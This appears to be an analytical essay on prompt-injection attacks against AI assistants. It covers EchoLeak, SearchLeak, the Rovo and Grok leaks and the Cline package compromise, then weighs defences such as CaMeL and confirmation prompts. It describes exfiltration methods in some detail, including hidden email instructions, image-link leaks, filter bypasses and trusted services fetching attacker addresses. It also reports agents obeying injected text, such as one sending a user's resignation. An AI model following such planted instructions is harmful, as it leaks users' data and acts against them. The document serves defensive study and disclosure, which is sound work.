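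Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim still had to ask Copilot a question relevant to the email. That requirement gave little protection, because an attacker could cover many office topics in one long email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, reports that this was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for a variety of questions. The data at risk included the user's chat history and any emails or files that Copilot had fetched for the conversation.

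Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind and built several defences, but EchoLeak got past all of them.

| Layer | Why it failed | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that scans incoming text for injections | The email read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI | Unsolved |
| Filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | It did not recognise an alternative way of writing a link | Ordinary gap |
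| Display of images in the answer | The browser loaded them automatically, without a click | Ordinary gap |
| List of addresses from which images may load | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request | Ordinary gap |

Microsoft needed about five months to fix this. In a Fortune article, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Sharon Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more problems in May. He considered five months very long for such a flaw, and thought it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim published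 its research.

No malicious use of EchoLeak is known. Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with the flaw before any customers were affected, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded "Exploitation: none" three days after the disclosure. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), which reproduces that record, also lists two scores out of 10 for how severe an attack could be. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, and NIST, the US standards institute, gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable software and alter some data.

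Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" from an AI product in general use. They also write that private reporting and the fix "prevented harm", which is the more useful description here because the only known attacks were Aim's own tests.

### Which layers were unsolved science

The classifier failed, and the model followed the email, because prompt injection is unsolved. Ravia explains that the instructions could easily have been meant for a human reader, and that good training data for such classifiers is scarce. A classifier that blocked every email asking someone to compile documents would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

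The other layers had ordinary web-security gaps. Microsoft could have extended its link filter to cover the form of link it had missed. It could also have refused to display external images. In a statement quoted by Checkmarx, a software security company, Google said that Gemini does not display such images, so EchoLeak's automatic loading does not apply to it. Tricking a trusted server into fetching an attacker's address is called server-side request forgery. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, listed it among the top ten web application risks in 2021.

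Microsoft evidently knew that data could leave through links and images, since its filter and list of allowed addresses were meant to prevent this. Greshake and colleagues had outlined attacks on email assistants in 2023, and later disclosures showed how the data could get out. In December 2024, a month before Aim's report, Willison (2024) wrote about a "growing list of AI labs" whose products could leak data through prompt injection. When EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft therefore had ample documentation of this kind of attack, although EchoLeak's exact combination of steps was new.

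Closing any one of the three ordinary gaps would have stopped this version of the attack, but not every version. Aim had also found a version that worked if the victim clicked a link, and another that worked through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

A gap is also much easier to close once someone has found it. Gruss's team spent about three months studying Copilot. The list of allowed addresses had more than two dozen entries, many covering a whole family of Microsoft services. One service that fetched outside addresses was enough to defeat the list. Gruss said Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points but failed because AI is unpredictable and there were so many places to attack.

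Copilot's customers could do even less, because according to Ravia, no setting available to their administrators would have prevented the attack. To be safe from EchoLeak in early 2025, a company would have had to stop using Copilot, or at least keep it away from sensitive data, without knowing that the flaw existed.

### SearchLeak

A year later, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Copilot's search function that could leak data in almost the same way. Its 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5 out of 10. It lists the flaw as not exploited and already fully mitigated, with no action required of customers.

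The security company Varonis found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot and named it SearchLeak. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the attacker's instructions were part of a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which the victim had to click once. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only after Copilot had finished its answer. By then the browser had already requested the image from Bing, which fetched the attacker's address. Login codes were an attractive target because they often remain valid for several minutes.

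In SearchLeak, the instruction came in a link that the victim had to follow, rather than hidden in an email. But Microsoft should have recognized the route the data took out, because the list of allowed addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had good reason to check whether any other service on the list would fetch an outside address. If it did check, it missed that Bing's image search would.

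The advisory does not give the date of Varonis' report, so it is unclear how long the fix took. The dates are clearer for two flaws that Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft learned of one, Reprompt, in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. The other, CoSnitch, could plant an attacker's instructions in Copilot's memory of a user when the user asked it to summarise a web page. Microsoft received the report of this flaw in December 2025 and patched it on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

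### Atlassian Rovo and Grok

Two security companies independently found ways to steal data through Rovo, software company Atlassian's AI assistant. Rovo can search Jira, which teams use to track their work, and Confluence, where they keep documents. One of the companies, Varonis, found an attack that needed one click on a link. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026 and paid a $6,000 reward, according to a record on the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd cited by The Hacker News (2026).

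In PromptArmor's attack, a user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo did so, but it also added the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opened that address. Someone who returned to the chat later would see only the suggested ticket updates.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that the attack worked even when an organisation had switched off Rovo's web search. Rovo could still use its tool for opening web addresses, and nothing stopped it from opening an address it had composed itself. Even a careful administrator could have assumed that switching off web search cut Rovo off from the web.

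PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May. Atlassian sent a case number and thanks but did not answer later messages, so PromptArmor published on 5 August while the flaw was still unfixed. This account comes only from PromptArmor, because Atlassian does not seem to have published one. The Hacker News found no update by 8 August and could not confirm whether a fix came later.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a similar problem. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, showed that instructions in a web page could make Grok leak data when a user asked for a summary of the page. He disguised the instructions so that Grok's filters would not detect them. The leaked data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages in the current conversation, according to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data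 Using Encrypted Prompt Injection*.

Gridinsoft found no public confirmation from xAI of a fix. According to Gridinsoft, Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. A day later, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described Grok as still leaking data.

xAI could not call this kind of leak new. In 2024 the security blog Embrace The Red had reported that a malicious image could make Grok send a user's chat messages to an outside server. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes how xAI closed the report and claimed that the flaw had no practical impact.

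| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask about a topic in the email | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt, consumer Copilot | Click a link | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | Ask for a summary of a web page | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link | Not public | By 4 June 2026 |
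| Rovo, link | Click a link | Not public | 8 July 2026 |
| Rovo, file | Upload a file and make a request | 23 May 2026 | Still open on 5 August |
| Grok | Ask for a summary of a web page | 3 June 2026 | Still open on 19 August |

Most of these fixes probably only blocked one route for sending data out. That would explain why similar flaws keep appearing, since each new feature or trusted address can open another route. Blocking these routes is still a sensible way to repair a product. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, about another Copilot flaw, argues that outside communication is the only part of such a system that anyone can realistically control. Microsoft also advises designers to expect some indirect injections to succeed.

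Vendors also disagree about what they have to fix. Checkmarx demonstrated a data leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat that required no click, but wrote that Microsoft did not commit to fixing the leak because the company did not consider it a vulnerability.

### The Cline package

The only known data thefts in these cases were tests by researchers. The clearest example of a real attack is the one on Cline, an AI coding tool. In February 2026 an unknown attacker published a tampered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed a second program that developers had not asked for.

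Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone could post a report, and the agent read its title, so an instruction in a title could make the agent run commands. Willison (2026) explains that an attacker could use those commands to tamper with stored files that Cline's release system later loaded, and so steal the password-like token Cline used to publish new versions.

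The security researcher Adnan Khan had found this flaw and tried to warn Cline privately. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline ignored his last email on 7 February. He published his findings two days later, and Cline's developers fixed the flaw about half an hour after that. The attacker may not have got the idea from Khan's article, because an account that the timeline attributes to the attacker had already been opening and closing test reports in January.

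Cline had removed the vulnerable agent but had not cancelled the exposed token, according to *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. On 17 February the attacker used the token to publish the tampered version, which stayed available for about eight hours.

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads during that time. Fewer people may have been affected than the title suggests, since one developer or automated system may download a program more than once. The extra program was OpenClaw, an AI agent that is not malicious in itself but can have full access to a computer. Cline reported that the attacker had not accessed users' data, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.

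This counts as an incident because somebody stole a credential and installed software on other people's computers without permission. The method is not fully certain, and a report title in the AI Incident Database still calls the tampering with stored files "suspected". If the usual account is correct, the attack began with an unsolved problem, since nobody knew how to make the agent ignore every malicious title, but it succeeded because Cline had not cancelled the token, which would have taken minutes.

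### Wallets and other reports of criminal use

Cryptocurrency wallets controlled by AI agents are an obvious target, because a thief who gets an agent to send money doesn't have to find a buyer for stolen data. Some thefts from these wallets may well have involved prompt injection, but in others the thief may have stolen a password or exploited an ordinary programming error. An article about a Grok exploit on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy lists unauthorised transfers among the possible consequences of injection, but it does not establish who lost money or how much.

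There is little evidence of other criminal use. Microsoft marked two more Copilot flaws from 2026 as "Not Exploited", according to entries reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26164* (2026). The Hacker News found no report that anyone had used either Rovo attack against a real organisation, though it warned that this doesn't rule out such use. The spies and criminals in Anthropic's misuse reports mostly used a model to attack others, rather than planting instructions in material that a victim's model would read.

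Some sources make the harm look larger than the evidence supports. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, treats SearchLeak as having directly caused harm through data theft, but Microsoft's advisory lists the vulnerability as not exploited. Automated forecasts can also mislead. On 16 November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, GCVE's record still showed a 7% estimated chance that someone would exploit it within 30 days.

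### Why so few thefts are known

Confirmed harm from prompt injection is small compared with the number of disclosed flaws. Willison has tagged 45 blog posts as covering attacks that use injection to extract private data, though this is only a rough count of disclosures because several posts can concern the same flaw. Only one attack, on Cline, is well documented, and it did limited damage.

Attackers may have easier methods. The groups in Anthropic's 2026 report managed with familiar techniques, while EchoLeak took a specialist team months to develop. The data must also be worth stealing, and an approximate location and a few chat messages from Grok are worth less to most criminals than a company's login codes. But the Cline attack shows that some people will use injection when it leads to something valuable.

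Thefts could also go undetected. EchoLeak would have left the victim with a broken image, and the browser's request would have gone to a Microsoft address that a company's security software probably trusted. With Rovo, the chat itself showed nothing unusual afterwards. People noticed the Cline attack partly because it installed a visible program on their computers, but a thief copying documents would have had no reason to leave such a trace.

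Poor detection could easily hide dozens of thefts, but it could hide thousands only if victims almost never noticed them. Suppose attackers had robbed 100 companies in this way, and each company had an independent 1% chance of noticing and reporting the theft. The chance of no reports at all would be about 37%. If each company's chance were 5%, the chance of no reports would be only 0.6%.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft is better able than its customers to look for past attacks. Its statements that nobody exploited these flaws are therefore better evidence than a lack of reports from customers would be. But they are still the company's own statements, and the advisory for SearchLeak does not explain how Microsoft checked.

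Patching has probably prevented some thefts. Researchers reported EchoLeak privately, and Microsoft could protect every customer at once by changing its own servers. But patching can't explain why no thefts are known from the months before each fix, or from the period when Grok's flaw was public and unpatched. A better explanation for those periods is that few or no attackers tried, or that thefts went undetected. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

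A low number of early incidents is weak evidence about later years, as the history of SQL injection showed. Prompt injection has been public since September 2022, and for much of that time few companies had given a model access to anything worth stealing.

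## System designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

Companies are now giving agents access to data and accounts worth attacking. They can't make a model ignore every hidden instruction, but they can build the surrounding software so that following one does little harm.

### Removing one of three ingredients

According to a rule Willison published in June 2025, an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker could have written, and has some way to send information out.

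Which one to remove depends on the product. A research assistant that browses the web often doesn't need the user's files. An email assistant needs private data, and strangers write much of what it reads, so its developer has to block every way it could send that data out. That is difficult, as the series of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot showed.

Willison also warned about the risk of users combining tools from different sources. A tool that reads email and a tool that opens web pages may each be safe alone, but an agent with both has everything an attacker needs. Vendors can't fix this because they don't control which tools users combine.

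The rule covers only theft, so an agent that can't send data out could still delete a user's files. David C recommends a broader principle, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Strangers could write the bug reports that Cline's agent read, so by this principle the agent should not have been able to run commands.

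Taken literally, the principle would stop an email assistant from answering a stranger's message, since a stranger can't send mail from the user's account. More elaborate designs avoid this problem by having one part of the system read and another part act.

### How CaMeL handles a request

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed an early version of this idea. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's results as variables, so the privileged model can output an instruction to display "the summary in VAR2" without reading the summary.

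CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, adds labels and rules to this design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) goes through an example from their paper in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

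1. The privileged model reads only the request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the notes. It labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. The program can insist on a format, such as a valid email address.
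4. The interpreter stores both results as variables. Because they came from the notes, they inherit the notes' labels.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that somebody wrote in advance, for example that the recipient must be a trusted address. If the address fails, the interpreter can ask the user.

If an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward every file on the drive, the attack fails because the privileged model never reads the line and its program has no step for forwarding other files. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up to CaMeL, explains that an injection in the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable.

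That can still be enough for an attacker to replace Bob's address with another one, and the 2023 design would send the document there. CaMeL's rule would catch the unfamiliar address. But if Bob's real address isn't on the trusted list, the interpreter has to prompt the user about that too, because it came from the same notes. The attacker could also change the name of the document. If the rules allow Bob to read the other document, he will receive the wrong one.

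### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimated how much this guarantee achieves on its own by examining 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that would not normally appear in the plan. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using only planned actions, so stopping it depended on the labels and rules.

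The guarantee also depends on the plan the privileged model writes. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the model wrote a program in which the file's contents could determine which tool to call, with every tool available. Some attacks succeeded when the rules were switched off.

Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program sets the variable "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. This would probably be hard to exploit, because the attacker doesn't write the program. But CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues built their own system and provided such a proof for it.

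A different problem arises when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent passed the summary to the messaging agent, which treated everything it received as a request from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan.

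The remedy was to give agents separate channels for instructions and data. Across five models, a set of 949 attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

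CaMeL also can't ensure that an answer is true. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's writer can still mislead the quarantined model into producing a false one. Developers also need to implement the whole design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that only checked commands against a policy and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks.

### The cost in lost function

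Agents complete fewer tasks partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. It must know in advance, for example, what format a tool's output will have. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on 112 professional tasks, with CaMeL's rules switched off. Planning without the data reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to be better at planning for data they can't see.

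CaMeL's security rules can prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these defences whose 97 tasks cover office work, Slack, banking and travel. With the rules off, it solved 67% of the banking tasks with one model and 71% with another. With the rules on, it solved 37.5% with both. Some of the tasks require an agent to read a file and make a payment based on it, which a rule against acting on untrusted data forbids.

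On the full benchmark, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), according to *SecureClaw* (2026). Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 solved 89% of the 97 tasks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and GPT-4.1 solved 75%. These runs aren't a matched comparison, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks solved. *SecureClaw* and the paper by Garby and colleagues also promote rival systems, and the researchers on both had less reason than CaMeL's inventors to get the best out of it.

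Their systems suggest that some of the loss is avoidable. *SecureClaw* solved 59 of the 97 tasks while letting the model react to each result. Garby and colleagues built an agent that lets the model approve particular uses of untrusted data before reading any of it. With GPT-5.2, the agent solved 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from can't prevent this, because the user chose to trust the file.

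These designs reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks most when it has to decide what to do as it goes along. CaMeL solved none of the changing, open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) with any of four older models. No attacks succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen face the same difficulty. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for everything that might appear. The model's plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

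An attacker could still push such an agent into the wrong branch. Most plans for browsing include a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. Clicking it took the agent to a site the attacker controlled.

These designs most restrict an assistant that must read any page and act freely on what it finds. A fixed plan is enough when a user wants to know which files are invoices. But when a user says "follow the installation steps on this page", the assistant can't list the steps until it has read the page.

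### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model. They ask instead which useful agents developers can build now. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The table lists their six patterns, including the dual LLM design and CaMeL's approach.

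| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Changing course because of what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into small, simple questions |
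| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as variables | Reacting directly to what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps depend on unknown text |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's wording before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that didn't survive the conversion |

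The patterns differ in what an attacker can still do. With map-reduce, an attacker can get a malicious file classed as an invoice, but can't affect how the agent treats other files. With plan-then-execute, an attacker can use a malicious calendar entry to change the text of an email the user asked for, but can't make the assistant send an extra one.

How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan also depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because other people's messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the results of one search to decide whether to run another.

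One proposed design for a car dealer's chatbot turns the customer's request into a database search, then removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. This would probably have prevented the offer of a Tahoe for one dollar, because the customer's instruction to call every reply legally binding would have been removed before the model replied.

### Asking the user to confirm

A simpler safeguard is to ask the user before every risky action. Willison doubted in 2023 that this would work, because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. This habit is now called approval fatigue.

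Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports Willison's view. Users of the programming agent approved 97% of its permission requests, though that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic also had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

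Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The study supported the company's decision to make auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. These limitations probably don't fully explain a sevenfold difference. But auto mode uses a classifier, so it offers no guarantee. It missed 7% of synthetic attacks in a separate test, even after improvements.

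Confirmation may work better when the software asks less often and about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. Suppose an assistant sends 40 emails a day, two of them to new addresses. Asking about all 40 would train the user to click without reading. The assistant might avoid this by asking only about the two. CaMeL's labels make this possible because the interpreter can use them to identify which addresses came from untrusted text.

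Even careful users can miss some attacks, such as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of an email that contains stolen data in invisible characters. Reviewing an email is also much harder through a voice assistant than on a screen.

A sandbox avoids many of these questions by isolating a program from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

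### Restricted modes and other products

Companies have begun to use these designs, mostly in partial or optional forms. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes a checker in Google's browser that was partly inspired by CaMeL. The main model still reads web pages and can be misled by them. A second model sees only a description of each proposed action and rejects the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task, though Google started with a simpler version of this limit than it had designed. The agent is supposed to ask the user before making purchases or taking other important actions.

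Microsoft has adopted label tracking more directly. Its *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. One message, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures. In another, Marco asks about them. The first message is labeled as readable only by Alex and Priya, and the second only by Alex and Marco, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The software therefore won't send that reply to Marco without asking, which prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

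The feature became available to developers in Microsoft's Agent Framework in May 2026, but it is experimental and off by default. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats data from that tool as trusted and public. Once the agent reads untrusted text, the software treats the agent as untrusted too for the rest of the task, unless the developer removes that text. This precaution can block harmless actions.

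OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional restricted mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode turns off agent mode and deep research, limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, and restricts images in answers. This removes or limits many of the features that make an assistant useful, and OpenAI says the mode is "not necessary for most users".

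OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that, even with the mode on, data may leak through connected apps and an instruction in an uploaded file can cause a wrong answer. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

### What developers could have built, and when

Developers had fewer options before 2025. Willison published his dual LLM design in April 2023, but only as a proposal in a blog post, without a benchmark. He called it "pretty bad" because it would make assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite a few proposals from 2024 for isolating untrusted text. The underlying idea of tracking where information flows is much older, and *CaMeLoT* traces it to computer security research from the 1970s.

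A company in 2024 therefore couldn't copy a well-tested design for a secure general assistant, but it could withhold private data or dangerous tools from its assistant, or block the ways the assistant could send data out. Willison's 2023 article had already warned developers to control links and images tightly, and in early 2025 EchoLeak used an image to send data out.

From the spring of 2025, developers also had CaMeL's published design, and by June they had six design patterns to choose from. They still couldn't make a product generally immune to prompt injection, but they could build a safer, less capable one. The decision test can therefore compare products released or kept on sale after that date with a specific alternative, though developers needed time to adopt the designs. An assistant with a narrow job would lose little usefulness under these designs, but one that had to read anything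 and act on it could lose most of what made it worth having.

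## Missing knowledge or the decision to deploy

By the middle of 2025, developers could build a general agent that attackers might hijack or a safer one that did less, and several companies kept selling the general kind. When such an agent does harm, one can blame the lack of a solution to prompt injection, or the company that released the agent without one. Each explanation depends on several claims, and listing them as premises makes it easier to see which one fails in a particular case.

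### The argument from missing knowledge

1. The failure produced the harm, which would not have happened without it.
2. No method available at the time could remove the failure at a tolerable loss of function.
3. Developers would have used such a method if it had existed.

If all three premises are true, the harm happened because the science was missing.

Premise 1 is probably false in *Moffatt*, because Air Canada's chatbot seems to have given a prewritten answer, so a cure for hallucination would not have helped. It is also doubtful for the espionage campaign, because a state-backed group could have used more staff or a model with published weights. A defender of the argument can plausibly reply that Claude let the group attack more organisations at once, but missing knowledge then explains only the additional break-ins.

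For prompt injection, there is good evidence for premise 2. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who wrote a text partly by its style, and that style can outweigh the markers developers put around the text. When they reworded malicious text to look less like the model's own reasoning, barely changing its meaning, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, according to Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. The researchers expect defence to remain a game of "whack-a-mole" until models can reliably tell whose text they are reading.

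The weak point of premise 2 is the word "tolerable". Somebody has to decide how much function a product may lose, so the premise already contains a decision about deployment. In one test, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of the tasks. Few people would use a general assistant like that, whatever its developer wanted. But New York's chatbot only had to tell businesses the rules, and the city could have done most of that by displaying the official text.

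Premise 3 is about what developers would have done, so the best evidence is how they have treated methods that did exist. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers tested seven AI browsers and found four vulnerable to attacks that made the agent hand over personal data. All seven companies could read the same research. The difference in results doesn't prove that the other three used it better, because an agent can also resist an attack simply because it can do less.

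Deployment seems to depend heavily on how much a remedy burdens users. Anthropic introduced auto mode, its automated check on risky actions, in March 2026. In August it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers and stopped charging them for the extra computation. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which removes useful features, is still optional. Premise 3 is therefore believable for a remedy that places almost no burden on users and much less so for one that makes the product worse. Even a remedy with little burden can take years to spread, as SQL injection showed.

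### The argument from the decision to deploy

1. The failure was documented before the harm.
2. The people who made the decision knew of it.
3. A feasible alternative would have prevented the harm.
4. The alternative would have cost less than the harm.

The first three premises are enough to show that a decision caused the harm, but showing that the decision was bad also requires premise 4. Somebody who rejects premise 4 can admit that a release hurt people and still defend the release.

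One objection to premise 1 is that researchers usually document a type of failure, not the particular one that later does damage. A warning can still be useful without predicting every detail. EchoLeak's exact steps were new, but refusing to load outside images would have stopped that version of the attack, along with the image-based leaks that researchers had already described.

Premise 2 is harder to establish for a company than for a person. A security team may know about a flaw while the manager who sets the launch date does not. Internal records would settle the question, but companies rarely publish them. The next best evidence is a public statement by a senior official, and one at OpenAI made such a statement about the company's browser.

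The human check that people who accept premise 3 often have in mind might not have worked. In Anthropic's study, testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Safer software can fail too. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* (2026), researchers used pop-up windows to get around Lockdown Mode and reach a user's chat history, and OpenAI had to patch it. The argument is strongest when the alternative depends on neither human attention nor new software, such as not giving an agent access to the data.

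Hindsight makes premise 4 look easier to satisfy than it is. A fair comparison weighs the benefits against the harm people could have expected beforehand across all users, including the many who come to no harm. Suppose ten million people use a browser agent, and giving it access to their accounts is worth $2 a month to each of them, or $20 million in total. If a successful attack costs $500, losses exceed the benefit only when attackers succeed more than 40,000 times a month, or against more than one user in 250. If they succeed against one user in 10,000 each month, the losses are $500,000 a month.

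These figures are invented, and the real ones are not public. Even the company can't count thefts that nobody notices. The total also doesn't show who bears the losses. They can fall on people whose messages are in the inbox, who never agreed to let an agent read them and get none of the $20 million.

### What OpenAI knew when it released Atlas

In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Willison complained that OpenAI said almost nothing about prompt injection in the launch announcement and left the subject mostly to a document from July. Within days, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, gave a much fuller account, which covered the tests, training and overlapping safeguards that OpenAI had prepared (Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security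 problem" and that attackers would put significant time and resources into it.

OpenAI had also built a safer alternative, "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. Stuckey recommended it for any task that didn't require those accounts, and thought the logged-in mode best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025), Willison praised the logged-out mode but called it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. Atlas was also supposed to pause on sensitive sites if the user looked away, but when Willison tested this on GitHub and on a bank's website, the agent continued both times.

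Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent, as Fortune (2025) reported that December. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to these attacks.

On 22 December OpenAI described an attack that its automated attacker had found. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. By then OpenAI had trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

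In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface" and called this a tradeoff. It also advised users not to tell the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. The advice is sensible, but it rules out some of the work people would most want an agent to do.

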